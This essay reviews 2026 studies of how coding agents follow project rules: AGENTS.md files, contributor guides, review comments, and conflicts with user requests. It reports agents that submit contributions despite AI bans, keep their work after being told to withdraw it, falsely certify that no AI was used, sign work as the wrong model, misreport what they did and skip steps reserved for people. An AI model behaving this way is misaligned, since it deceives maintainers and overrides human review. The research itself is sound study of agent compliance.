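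Other evidence gives no reason to avoid ordinary prohibitions. Huang and colleagues found that agents broke rules in 20.8% of cases when the rule forbade or limited something, and in 23.8% when it required an action or a minimum. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* reports that earlier research found prohibitions were the only rules that, on their own, improved an agent's performance, though performance is not the same as compliance.

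### One function or the whole session

The percentages from the two marker experiments are not comparable. McMillan counted functions, so an agent that marked 14 out of 15 scored 93% for that session. Tsuchida and colleagues used a stricter measure, under which the same session counts as a failure.

Small lapses add up quickly under that measure. If an agent has a 98% chance of marking each function, independently of the others, its chance of marking all 15 functions in a session is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. At 90% per function, the figure drops to 21%. In sessions of this length, Sonnet 5's range from 17.3% to 71.6% would correspond to a range of only 89% to 98% per function. Tsuchida and colleagues don't report how many functions the agents changed per session, and with fewer than 15, the per-function differences would be larger.

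The two measures differ widely in McMillan's data. In the main group of sessions, Sonnet 4.6 marked about 63% of all functions, but it marked every function in only 394 of 1,150 sessions, or 34%. Nearly all of those complete sessions came from two small assignments that usually needed a single function. On the three larger assignments, McMillan's totals imply that the agent marked every function in at most 16 of 690 sessions, or about 2%.

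Which measure is more useful depends on the rule. If a naming convention holds in 95% of functions, the code is still fairly consistent. But if an audit relies on the marker to find every function that an agent has touched, a single omission makes the audit incomplete. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, agents followed the identifier rule, which stated its own priority, almost perfectly, partly because they had to apply it to only one endpoint per run.

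The same problem arises when an agent has to follow many different rules once each. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 coding tasks in three harnesses, with an average of 33 yes-or-no checks per task. The checks covered instruction files as well as the user's request and the harness's own instructions and tool descriptions, and three language models judged the results. The models passed 79.75% to 85.64% of the checks, but passed every check in only 9.66% to 28.11% of the tasks.

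The best model, Opus 4.5, completed 28% of tasks without a violation. If it had failed checks independently at its average rate, it would have completed fewer than 1% without one, so its failures must have been concentrated in some tasks and some kinds of instruction. Multiplying probabilities, as in the example with 15 functions, can therefore make an agent look less reliable over a whole task than it is.

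Ding and colleagues also found that most models were less likely to pass every check in longer sessions, with Opus 4.5 as an exception. This resembles the decline McMillan found, but harder tasks tend to take more steps, so session length may not be the cause.

Instruction files were not the main source of failure in *OctoBench*. In Kilo and Droid, the two harnesses that used AGENTS.md, the models passed 89% to 99% of the checks based on that file, and passed all of them in 64% to 98% of the tasks where it applied. These rates are higher than the 59.8% that Voria and colleagues measured in real projects, but the models were newer, and *OctoBench* selected rules that a judge could clearly mark as followed or broken, such as naming conventions and type annotations. It also had no runs without the file for comparison.

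## Rules the agent has to find: contributor guides and code reviews

In one SWE-bench task, an agent fixed a bug in Django, a Python library for building websites, and its patch passed every test. But the patch contained the line `self.assertTrue(all(...))`, and Django's developer documentation tells contributors to use `assertIs` when a test checks for true or false. Unlike `assertIs`, `assertTrue` also accepts other values that Python treats as true, such as the number 5. The choice had no practical effect here because `all` returns only `True` or `False`, but a Django reviewer might still have sent the patch back.

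*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses this patch to introduce SWE-CC, a benchmark that measures how well agents follow the rules that projects publish for contributors. Projects wrote most of these rules for people and spread them over documentation sites, templates and settings files. A harness doesn't load these sources the way it loads AGENTS.md, so the agent has to find them. Only four of the 12 projects in SWE-CC have a file for coding agents, and Django's is for agents that review code rather than write it.

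### How a guide becomes 823 checks

The 12 projects are those used in SWE-bench Verified. For each one, Claude Opus 5 started at the documentation's entry page for contributors, followed the links from there, and also read the pull request templates and any files for agents. It split what it found into 1,759 rules, each with a condition under which it applies and a behaviour it requires. The researchers kept the 823 rules that were mandatory, concerned something a contributor does, and could be checked from the record of a run. Claude turned these into small checking programs.

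SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has this rule for commit messages: "Keep the first line 71 characters or less." The program collects every commit from the run and checks whether the first line of each message is within the limit. If the agent made no commit, the rule doesn't apply, and the run counts neither for nor against the agent.

Django has a nearly identical limit of 72 characters, but SWE-CC leaves it out because the surrounding text lets contributors depart from it. Other rules contradict each other across projects, so an agent that writes commit messages the same way everywhere will break some of them. Django's rules call for an issue number in the commit message, while Flask's forbid one. Django's also call for a summary in the past tense with a full stop at the end, while most projects use the opposite convention.

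Few of the rules are as easy to check as a character limit. To check Django's past-tense rule, the program looks for a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms. It agreed with a human reader on 99.6% of 3,661 commits. About two thirds of the 823 programs rely on approximations like this, and some work less well. Two people reviewed 150 programs and accepted about 87%, after weighting for the size of each project. Most of the faulty programs applied a rule to cases it doesn't cover, and the researchers did not correct them. However, using only the 294 exact programs changes the compliance rates by at most 4.7 percentage points.

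### Four models with a link and with a file

Four models attempted the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. Besides fixing the bug, they had to make a real commit and write a pull request description, and they could edit tests and documentation. In half the runs, the prompt linked to the project's online guidelines and told the agent to fetch and read them before starting work. In the other half, the prompt told the agent to read a local file that listed the project's rules one by one.

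The compliance rate here is the share of applicable rules that the agent followed, leaving out those the checking program could not decide.

| Model and harness | Tried to fetch the guidelines | Got any of their text | Compliance with a link | Compliance with one file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, mini-SWE-agent | 50.0% | 13.2% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenHands | 75.6% | 43.2% | 55.3% | 67.5% |
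| Gemini 3.7 Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 10.0% | 0.4% | 53.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenHands | 2.8% | 1.0% | 56.3% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 34.8% | 10.6% | 61.3% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenHands | 51.0% | 31.6% | 63.8% | 71.2% |
| Kimi K2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 3.6% | 0.2% | 55.9% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenHands | 3.6% | 0.6% | 57.2% | 62.4% |
| Average | 28.9% | 12.6% | 56.9% | 65.7% |

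When given a link, the agents violated 43.1% of the rules, but their code passed the hidden tests in about 83% of the runs.

Rules on AI-assisted contributions, such as a duty to disclose the use of AI, strongly influence this result. They account for about 39% of all violations but only a fifth of the cases that the programs decided, as calculated from the paper's tables. For all other rules, the violation rate is about 33% with a link and 25% with the file.

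Dang and colleagues also report that about half of the violations (50.3% in runs that solved the task) occurred during the work, such as committing without first running the tests, and not in the final product. But they sort rules by the evidence needed to check them, and they group rules on disclosing how the work was done with those that need a record of the whole run. An agent that fails to mention AI in its pull request therefore probably counts as breaking a rule during the work, even though the omission is in the final product. Such violations are common enough that they could make up much of that half.

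The paper also gives a lower figure, 34.1%, for what looks like the same thing. In runs that solved the task, agents violated an average of 7.7 of the 22.6 rules that applied. This figure is lower than the 43.1% mainly because it treats rules that couldn't be judged as if the agent had followed them. About 17% of applicable rules couldn't be judged from the evidence in the run. For instance, a rule that a new test must fail on the old code can be checked only by running that test. Leaving out the undecided rules, as the 43.1% does, reduces the 22.6 to about 19 and raises the violation rate to 41%. The 43.1% is the better estimate of how often agents break a rule that someone can check.

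An agent can get a higher compliance rate by doing less, even when the rate is calculated correctly. In an example from the paper, a one-line commit without a description triggered six rules and broke none, while a fuller submission triggered 24 and broke one. The paper therefore also reports how many rules each agent's work triggered. Because the tasks are all bug fixes, 304 of the 823 rules did not apply in any run.

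### Failing to find a rule and failing to apply it

An agent that hasn't seen a rule can follow it only by luck, by habit or by copying code that already follows it. When the prompt linked to the guidelines, agents usually didn't see the rules. They tried to fetch the guidelines in only 28.9% of the runs, although the prompt explicitly told them to, and more than half of those attempts produced nothing because the harness cut the output short or the agent mishandled the reply. Agents look for rules even less often without such an instruction. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) found that agents opened rule files on their own initiative in 3.5% of runs, not counting an AGENTS.md that the harness had already loaded.

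The local file removed most of this obstacle. Agents opened it in 91.6% of the runs, and nearly all of its text reached the model. Compliance rose by 8.75 points on average, but about four fifths of the violations remained. Failure to apply the rules therefore seems to be the bigger problem.

The answer depends heavily on the kind of rule, though. These rates are averages of the two harnesses.

| Kind of rule | Compliance with a link | Compliance with one file |
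|---|---|---|
| Git and commit conventions | 62% | 89% |
| Pull request and release information | 38% | 55% |
| Tests and test style | 69% | 73% |
| Language and framework style | 84% | 86% |
| Documentation | 62% | 62% |

SymPy's commit conventions set a limit of 71 characters, which an agent can't guess but can easily follow once it knows. Most violations of commit conventions therefore happened because the agent hadn't found the rule. The file adds little for language style rules, because agents already follow most of them by default. Giving agents the text of documentation rules made no difference, so the problem must lie in how agents apply them or in the checks.

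Some of the violations that remained when the file was available weren't failures to apply a rule either. Kimi K2.5 opened the file in only 42.6% of its runs in mini-SWE-agent, where its compliance rose by one point. Faulty checking programs produce violations that no agent can avoid. A few rules require a person to certify that they have read and understood the change, which an agent working alone cannot truthfully do. The file could also be long. Matplotlib, a charting library, has 167 mandatory rules, and the experiment doesn't show whether agents would have done better with only the ten or twenty rules relevant to the task.

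### Current rules and older code

Dang and colleagues read each project's latest developer documentation in August 2026, but the tasks come from SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023. The code is therefore at least three years older than the rules, a mismatch the paper doesn't discuss. For example, one of Django's current rules requires code to pass zizmor, a checking program that did not exist when SWE-bench came out.

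The mismatch probably makes agents look less compliant than they would be in an up-to-date repository. If a project adopted a convention after the date of the task, the surrounding code, which agents tend to copy, follows the old one. Suppose Django had introduced its `assertIs` rule after the version the agent was working on. The agent would see `assertTrue` throughout the neighbouring tests, use it too, and be marked as breaking the rule. Commit messages should be less affected because the agent writes them from scratch. The mismatch also has a small opposite effect, since agents are not marked down for breaking rules the project has since dropped.

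An agent that ignored the link still disobeyed its prompt, however old the code was. But the 43.1% figure doesn't measure how often the patches would have broken the rules in force at the time, and the published results aren't enough to work out the size of the error.

RepoNorm also found many violations, and it avoids this problem by scoring agents against rules from the same version of the repository as the code. He and colleagues tested three small models on 121 tasks. With no added guidance, the agents satisfied 88% to 96% of the rules about how the software behaves, but only 25% to 34% of those about what a contribution must include, such as tests, documentation, type annotations and changelog entries. In one task from Jinja, Qwen 3.5 Flash extended a filter, wrote tests, updated the documentation in the code and passed all 171 functional checks, but didn't add the entry in `CHANGES.rst`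 that Jinja's contributor guide requires.

Here too, agents missed more than half of the contribution rules, satisfying 33% to 49% of them when they could consult the rules that RepoNorm had gathered and sorted by folder. The percentages aren't comparable with those in SWE-CC because the models and the mix of rules differ, but agents can clearly miss most of a guide's rules even without the influence of old code.

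### Preferences that appear only in reviews

Contributor guides also have gaps. *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (2026) notes that repositories often say little about what a submission must contain and how review works, and fills the gap partly with past review comments. In a code review, another developer reads a proposed change and can ask for corrections before the project accepts it. Reviewers' objections often record preferences that aren't written down anywhere else.

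These preferences are also more specific than what instruction files usually contain. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that review comments that refer to something outside the change mostly name a specific item in the existing code, such as a function. For the to-do application, a reviewer might ask why the new endpoint formats dates itself when `format_date` already does that. An instruction file with general advice on testing and architecture would not have prevented this duplication.

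*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-SHIELD, a benchmark built from such comments. A language model extracted individual suggestions from the review threads of six projects, and a further step checked whether the developers had changed the code accordingly. The model then merged related suggestions from different threads into "design constraints", each of which describes a problem, one or more acceptable solutions and when each solution applies. Human annotators reviewed the proposed links between constraints and tasks and kept 1,787 links, covering 495 tasks.

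One constraint is that a Django function for locking files should catch only `BlockingIOError`, the error that arises when something else holds the lock. Catching the broader `OSError` would change behaviour that existing programs rely on. The agent's patch caught every `OSError`, and a reader couldn't tell from the code that Django's developers would object.

Since a program can't easily recognise every acceptable solution, three language models judged each patch and the majority decided. Their verdicts matched those of human experts in 80.8% of a sample. Depending on the agent, between 33% and 50% of patches satisfied every constraint that applied to them. The rest either violated at least one constraint or had none that applied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result: 50.2% of its patches satisfied all applicable constraints, 37.2% violated at least one, and 12.7% had none that applied.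 Whether a patch passed its tests had almost no relation to whether it met the constraints.

These models date from 2025, and current ones may do better. The agents also couldn't have found every constraint by searching the repository. Some constraints come from the review of the pull request that solved the task. That review happened after the version of the code the agent receives, so the agent could only infer the preference from the existing code or happen to share it. Yu and colleagues also noticed that some patches the projects' developers had approved violated constraints. Neither they nor Dang and colleagues measured how often human contributors do this, so we don't know whether agents are any worse.

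In a second test, the researchers showed agents the constraints for the task and asked them to revise their patches. This helps distinguish agents that don't know a preference from agents that know it but don't act on it, much as the local file does in SWE-CC. The share of patches with a violation fell by at most 6.35 percentage points and stayed above 30% for every model. In one case, the agent understood that it should reuse an existing implementation of `min` and `max` but didn't make it the first choice, so its code still sometimes fell back on its own version. No comparison group revised its patches without seeing the constraints, so even the small improvement may be partly due to the second attempt. Most models also passed fewer tests after the revision.

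### Review comments as executable tests

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids model judges by keeping only requests that a test can check. It excludes vague comments and those about naming, formatting and documentation, so it doesn't cover many of the conventions that reviewers care about.

The method moves a reviewer's request into a different project. An agent finds a place in another repository where the same request would make sense, plants a bug there and writes two tests. One checks that a patch fixes the bug, and the other checks that it also meets the request. In one task, a function that exports data silently accepts types it can't handle, and the fix should raise an error instead. The reviewer's request is for the error message to name the unsupported type. The second test tries to export a column of complex numbers and checks that the message contains `complex128`.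 To show that the two requirements are independent, the benchmark includes one patch that passes only the first test and another that passes both.

There are 303 such tasks in 75 Python repositories. Four models attempted each task twice, once with the request in the prompt and once without it. The table omits GPT-4o-mini, which fixed too few bugs to be informative.

| Model | Bug fixed, request withheld | Bug fixed, request given | Request met, when withheld | Request met, when given |
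|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 74.9% | 54.6% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% | 61.7% | 50.7% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.0% | 66.7% | 54.2% | 64.4% |

The last two columns count only patches that fixed the bug. These models met the reviewer's request about half the time when the prompt left it out, so many of these requests ask for what a careful programmer would do anyway. Including the request raised that rate by 10 to 16 points. Still, across all four models, 221 of the 644 working patches (34%) did not do something the prompt explicitly requested.

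Requests to extend a fix beyond the reported case, for example to similar inputs that the bug report didn't mention, were among the harder ones for GPT-5.5. It met 63% of them, compared with 82% of requests to keep a missing value distinct from an empty one. Extending a fix gives the agent more to work out, because it has to find where else the fix belongs.

*SWE-Gate* measures whether an agent can meet one extra requirement while fixing a bug. The agent didn't have to find that requirement, so the 34% is a fairly direct measure of failure to apply a rule. Because the requests come from other projects, the results don't show whether an agent understands what a repository's own maintainers want.

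### From one comment to a general rule

Both benchmarks depend on a language model to turn a comment about one code change into a criterion for judging others. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, examined how much this conversion alters the content. They run Kleene, a tool at the Japanese company GA technologies that reviews a developer's changes before a colleague does. Kleene uses rules that a model extracted from old review threads.

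Kleene has a sensible test for which review comments to keep. A model reviews the old change without the human comment, and if it raises the same point in any of up to three attempts, the point doesn't need a rule. The model missed the point in 627 of the 974 threads with a recorded test. Other filters were supposed to remove trivial and one-off remarks beforehand, so this suggests that reviews contain many useful points that a model wouldn't raise by itself.

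The resulting rules go beyond what the reviewers said. The researchers traced 12 rules in detail and found 56 clauses that Kleene later cited as the reason for a comment. Only two of these clauses appeared outright in the original thread. Another 38 added conditions or steps to something a reviewer had said, and 16 had no corresponding passage. The 12 rules aren't a random sample, and a model did most of this classification. However, one of the researchers checked the rules independently and found added content in 11 and no source for the twelfth.

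Some of the additions may be improvements, since a remark about one line has to become more general before it can apply elsewhere. But the original comments were already quite useful. One thread was a single sentence asking a colleague to write "opportunity" in full. On ten invented changes that each contained a problem, a reviewing model caught three with no guidance, eight with the unedited thread and ten with the extracted rule. The difference between eight and ten is too small to mean much, and in both cases that the model missed with the thread, it described the underlying problem but left out a detail that the scoring required.

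## When the request and the project's rules conflict

Most rules in a contributor guide add something to the user's request, such as a test or a changelog entry, but a few forbid the request itself. For example, if an open-source project bans AI-written code, an agent breaks the project's rules by fixing a bug and preparing a pull request as its user asked.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, a July 2026 study by Wenhao Yang, Runzhi He and Minghui Zhou, tested four agents in projects with rules about AI contributions. Even when AGENTS.md contained the text of a ban, the agents declined to contribute in only three of 116 runs. This may be because they gave the user's request priority over the file, as several official sources say they should. This priority works well when users deliberately make an exception to their own rule, but much less well when they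 have forgotten the rule or when it is somebody else's.

### The RepoComplianceBench tasks

Yang, He and Zhou collected 455 rules from the written AI policies of 102 open-source communities and tested four kinds:

- A refusal rule bans AI-generated contributions.
- A disclosure rule requires contributors to state that they used AI.
- A verification rule requires them to run certain checks before they submit.
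- A handoff rule reserves a step, such as opening the pull request, for a person.

One project can keep these rules in several places. For example, llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own computer, has its refusal and handoff rules in AGENTS.md. Its disclosure and verification rules are in the contributor guide and the pull request template, which an agent has to find itself.

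The researchers' benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, has 106 tasks from 49 repositories. Each task pairs a simple bug report with one rule. The rule's exact text had to be in the repository before the developers fixed the bug, which avoids the mismatch in SWE-CC between old code and current rules. The agent had to fix the bug, commit the change and fill in a pull request description. Its copy of the repository had no connection to the original project, so no maintainer received the result.

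DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The agents attempted most tasks three times, each time from a fresh copy of the repository: once with it unchanged, once with a general reminder in AGENTS.md to comply with the project's AI policy, and once with the exact rule in that file. In 19 tasks the rule was already in a file that the harness loads, so the agents attempted those only in the unchanged repository. If an agent broke the rule in an unchanged repository, the researchers also sent it one message that named the rule and asked it to correct its work. A program checked plain facts, such as which commands the agent had run, and a language model judged the rest.

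### Which rules the agents followed

The table shows how many runs complied before any feedback. It leaves out handoff rules, for which each agent had only nine or ten usable runs.

| Rule | Added to AGENTS.md | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nothing | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| | Reminder | 0 of 28 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
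| | Exact rule | 0 of 27 | 0 of 29 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Disclosure | Nothing | 7 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| | Reminder | 4 of 29 | 9 of 29 | 18 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| | Exact rule | 6 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Verification | Nothing | 14 of 26 | 1 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 11 of 26 |
| | Reminder | 12 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 12 of 26 |
| | Exact rule | 12 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 23 of 25 | 11 of 26 |

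The rows with nothing added mostly measure the agents' defaults. In 242 of the 248 violations in those runs, the agent had never opened the file that contained the rule. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks often, but neither the reminder nor the rule made any difference, so it probably tends to run checks anyway.

The rows with the exact rule are better evidence about conflict, because the harness had put the rule in the agent's prompt. GPT-5.5 declined three times with the ban in its prompt and once after the reminder, so the abstract's claim that agents never refused under any condition is slightly too strong. The other three agents never declined in either condition. With about 30 runs each, their true refusal rate could still be as high as about 12%, but a maintainer who put a ban in AGENTS.md and expected agents to respect it would nearly always be disappointed.

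Disclosure rose from 35 of 120 runs to 70 of 120 when the exact rule was in the file. All of the increase came from three agents, and DeepSeek did not improve. Verification did not improve, which is odd because an agent can fix a bug and also run the tests. The paper's introduction lists reminders and quoted rules among the measures that raise verification to 90% or more, but only the feedback message raised it that far.

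Agents followed both rules much more often after feedback. GPT-5.3-Codex had run the required checks in one of 25 runs, but it ran them in all 27 runs where the researchers pointed out the omission. Including runs that complied from the start, all four agents reached at least 90% on verification. On disclosure, Sonnet reached 97%, GPT-5.5 96%, DeepSeek 81% and GPT-5.3-Codex 55%. DeepSeek and GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower because a disclosure had to name the company that actually made the model, and both sometimes signed their work as Claude. Some agents also ticked a box in the project's template to certify that nobody had used AI.

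After the same kind of message about a ban, Sonnet withdrew its contribution in seven of 30 runs, DeepSeek in four of 27, GPT-5.3-Codex in two of 30 and GPT-5.5 in none of 30. The agents did no better with handoff rules, which reserve a step for a person. In 37 usable runs across the four agents, none left that step to a person unprompted, and only DeepSeek did so after feedback, three times.

### Why the agents kept going

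Yang, He and Zhou conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work but resist those that undo it. Their conclusion fits the feedback results, since running a test adds to a finished patch and withdrawing the patch discards it. But it cannot explain the results when the ban was in AGENTS.md from the start, because the agent had no work to undo yet.

Precedence could explain those runs, since an agent that ranks the request above the file would make the requested contribution even though the file forbade it. But the feedback came after the request, so an agent that obeys the latest message should then have withdrawn. The agents kept the contribution in 104 of 117 such runs. The exact wording of the feedback matters because the paper describes it in one place as asking the agent to fix its submission and in another as asking it to withdraw. An agent that reads "fix" might reasonably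 edit its patch instead of abandoning it.

The researchers also suggest that training rewards agents for finishing tasks and never for stopping. They did not test this explanation, but it would account for both sets of results. The prompt can also push an agent to finish. OpenAI tuned its suggested prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex partly for "bias for action", and notes that people may want more clarifying questions in real use than in an evaluation.

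There is little evidence that more capable models resist withdrawal more strongly. The claim rests largely on GPT-5.5 withdrawing in none of 30 runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in two of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5 was also the only agent that ever declined when the ban was in AGENTS.md.

The scores may also have been lower because the standard was stricter than most maintainers would need. A run counted as a refusal only if the agent said it was declining because the project does not accept AI contributions. If an agent had fixed the bug in the user's copy and warned the user not to submit the patch, the researchers would have counted a violation, even though nothing would have reached the project. They don't report how many agents gave such a warning.

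The user did not mention the rule in any of the conditions. The study therefore shows what agents do when a request happens to conflict with a rule, but not what they would do if the user explicitly told them to ignore or follow it.

### What the official sources say about precedence

The AGENTS.md site states that "explicit user chat prompts override everything". The word "explicit" matters because a request that doesn't mention tests is hardly an explicit instruction to leave them out.

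OpenAI's documentation for Codex explains how instruction files rank against one another but not how they rank against the user's request. That second ranking appears in the prompts that Codex gives its models. *prompt to read AGENTS.md files*, a change to the Codex source code, tells the model to obey every AGENTS.md that covers a file it edits, but to put direct instructions from the system, developer or user first. *System Prompt of Codex*, a copy of a Codex prompt, contains the same ranking. These instructions may have influenced the two Codex agents that Yang, He and Zhou tested, but the agents in OpenCode and Claude Code behaved much the same way, so Codex's prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

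OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the most detailed account. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's rules at the top, then those of developers who build on its models, then those of users. Text that a model reads through a tool has no authority of its own, but a user can give it some. OpenAI expects a coding assistant to treat a user's request to implement a feature as implicit permission to follow AGENTS.md, README files and relevant code comments.

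On this account, a file has authority because the user would want the agent to follow it, and how much authority it has depends on the risk. OpenAI wants the model to follow instructions in a tool's output that the user clearly intends and that carry little risk, and to ignore those that are clearly unrelated to the task. If the user may have intended an instruction but following it could cause serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should proceed on its best guess and "loudly call out the assumption" in its final answer.

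The Model Spec also covers messages of equal rank, such as the main AGENTS.md and the request in a Codex prompt. A later message replaces an earlier one that it contradicts, overrides or makes irrelevant. The typed request comes after the file, so it takes precedence if the two directly contradict each other. If they are compatible, both apply.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code has no rule for a request that contradicts CLAUDE.md, but it does cover conflicts between a project's rules and Claude Code's built-in instructions on commits and pull requests. Anthropic recommends turning off the built-in instructions when the two conflict. A user who wants a rule to rank above ordinary messages can add it to the system prompt when starting the program.

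These sources describe how companies intend their models to behave, and the models don't always comply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### An exception the user means to make

Suppose the to-do application's AGENTS.md requires field names such as `created_at`. The project's owner asks for the new endpoint and adds, "Use `createdAt` here. I know it breaks our naming rule, but the mobile app expects it." The owner knows the rule, gives a reason and is entitled to make exceptions, so the agent should write `createdAt`. The AGENTS.md site, the Codex prompts and the Model Spec all support this answer.

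The exception covers one field in one endpoint, so the agent has no reason to rename fields elsewhere or change the rule in AGENTS.md. Because the rule still applies, an agent in a later session might "correct" the field and break the mobile app. A short code comment explaining why the name differs would make that less likely.

If the owner had written only "return the date as `createdAt`", the agent couldn't tell whether they remembered the naming rule. It should probably still use that name, because the owner asked for that exact spelling and can easily change it later. If the agent mentioned the rule in its final message, an owner who had forgotten it could reconsider.

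### A rule the user has forgotten

Suppose the owner types "quickly add an endpoint that returns a task", having forgotten that AGENTS.md requires a test for every new endpoint. The agent can add the endpoint and write the test, so the request and the rule don't contradict each other. The principle that "the prompt wins" therefore doesn't settle whether to write the test.

The word "quickly" is ambiguous. The owner might want the agent to skip the test, but they might also want a small change or no questions, or be in a hurry for the result. If the agent reads it as permission to skip the test, it treats a vague hint as an exception the owner never stated.

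OpenAI draws a similar line for its models' default behaviour. A model may adjust its tone or style based on context alone, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only if the user explicitly asks. OpenAI doesn't apply this distinction to project files, but a team could say in AGENTS.md which rules an agent may relax when a request seems to call for it, and which hold until someone explicitly waives them. The AGENTS.md site's sample instruction to add tests "even if nobody asked" already does this for tests. *System Prompt of Codex* similarly requires the agent to run the checks that AGENTS.md lists, even after a change to the documentation.

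The user who forgot the rule about tests may well have written it. Developers write down such rules partly because they know they won't mention them every time. If leaving tests out of a request canceled the rule, it would never apply when they needed it.

Adding the test is safer, because an unwanted test for one endpoint is a few lines that the owner can delete, while a missing test may go unnoticed until the endpoint breaks. Still, the request is more recent evidence of what the owner wants than the file is. The rule may be out of date, or the owner may be building a demonstration that they plan to delete tomorrow. If the rule required running the full set of tests and these took more than 20 minutes, as they do in opshin, the agent could instead run the relevant tests and tell the owner that it had not run the rest.

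If the owner had typed "skip the tests", this would be the same as the field name case, and the agent should skip them.

### A rule that isn't the user's to waive

Suppose the to-do application uses an open-source date library whose maintainers ban AI-generated contributions. The user finds a bug in the library and tells the agent to fix it, open a pull request and ignore the policy. The user knows the rule, and this instruction is as explicit as the one about `createdAt`, so the agent should submit the patch if it follows the simple order of precedence.

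But the user can't give permission on the maintainers' behalf. The user decides what the agent does on their computer and what goes into their copy of the library, while the maintainers decide what the project accepts. A rule about which message takes priority determines what the agent will do, but doesn't affect whether the project allows the contribution.

The Model Spec leaves a little room for the maintainers' wishes. Maintainers are neither the user nor the developer, so they have no place in its ranking, and AGENTS.md has only the authority that the user gives it. OpenAI tells the model to consider third parties' preferences when it interprets instructions, and also forbids it to adopt goals of its own, such as enforcing laws or morality. A model could decline to submit the patch without taking on such a goal, but the document is unclear about what it should do if the user insists.

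The agent doesn't have to refuse the whole request. Open-source licences generally let people change their own copies, so the agent can fix the bug in the user's copy and get the user's application working. The conflict begins when the user wants to submit the patch to the project. The agent can then explain the policy and leave the user to ask the maintainers for an exception or write their own fix. It should not tick a box saying that nobody used AI, even if the user asks it to, because that would deceive the maintainers.

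The same problem can arise inside a company, as with OpenAI's sample rule about notifying the security team when payment keys change. A developer from another team may have access to the keys and clearly ask the agent to change them without telling the security team, but only someone responsible for security can waive the notice.

Some rules in these files exist because of a law. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, recommends an AGENTS.md rule that bars agents from publishing anything until a named person has approved it. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who publishes AI-generated text meant to inform the public to label it as such, unless a person has reviewed the text and a named person takes editorial responsibility for it. A user who is that named person can approve the text, but nobody can waive the labelling requirement by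 telling the agent to skip the approval.

Often the agent can't know which situation it is in. If the user who wants to ignore the date library's policy is also its lead maintainer, the same request is a legitimate exception, like `createdAt`. The repository may show a name and email address for the user, but these don't establish what the user has the right to decide.

### What each policy costs

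An agent that always obeys the request is predictable, and its user stays in control of a tool that runs on their own computer with their own account. This policy also protects users from instruction files that can be years out of date, and from strangers' repositories that may contain instructions meant to harm whoever opens them. It works less well for users who forget their own rules and for people outside the conversation, such as maintainers, who have to review whatever agents submit. Generating a plausible patch now takes far less effort than reviewing one. Yang, He and Zhou cite the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, who closed a wave of fabricated security reports written with AI and called the burden "death by a thousand slops".

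Obeying the file would spare maintainers some of that work and keep a team's code consistent no matter who is typing. It would also make the agent very frustrating to use. An owner who wants `createdAt` would have to edit AGENTS.md to get it, then undo the edit. An agent can also do damage by applying a sensible rule too literally, as Codex CLI did with the rule against duplicate requests in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. Tang and colleagues found that developers already often complain that agents disregard what they type.

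Only asking the user can settle whether they also maintain the library. The answer might be wrong or dishonest, but the user would then be responsible for it. But an agent that works overnight may have to wait until morning for a reply. OpenAI notes that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than those in the study, may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For longer tasks, OpenAI advises giving it room to make reasonable assumptions. Frequent questions about trivial matters may also lead users to approve everything out of habit, a risk that OpenAI mentions in the Model Spec. Asking is usually worth the interruption before a pull request to somebody else's project, but rarely over one field name.

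The remaining policy is to proceed and report the conflict. It suits the forgotten test, since the owner gets the endpoint at once, along with a note that the agent added a test because AGENTS.md requires one. It works only if the agent notices the conflict and reports it truthfully. But Tang and colleagues found many cases in which agents misreported their own work, and the agents that Sun and colleagues tested rarely warned the user about a security flaw they had copied. A report also comes too late if the agent has already opened the pull request or changed the payment keys.

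A sensible agent would therefore combine these policies. It can follow the clearest instruction when a choice affects only the user's code and is easy to reverse, and mention any conflict afterwards. It should ask before taking a step that is hard to undo or affects people outside the conversation, and skip the step if nobody is there to answer. This is close to what OpenAI recommends for instructions in files. The handoff results suggest that agents in mid-2026 seldom did this, at least when the step was part of the task.

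### Controls outside the agent

The Apache Software Foundation argues that telling a person to review a text doesn't stop an agent from posting it, but telling the agent not to post does. The handoff results cast doubt on the second claim, because only three of the 37 runs left the reserved step to a person, even after a message that named the rule. The sample is small and the tasks were bug fixes rather than publishing text, but a project that relies on such a rule would still be taking a considerable risk.

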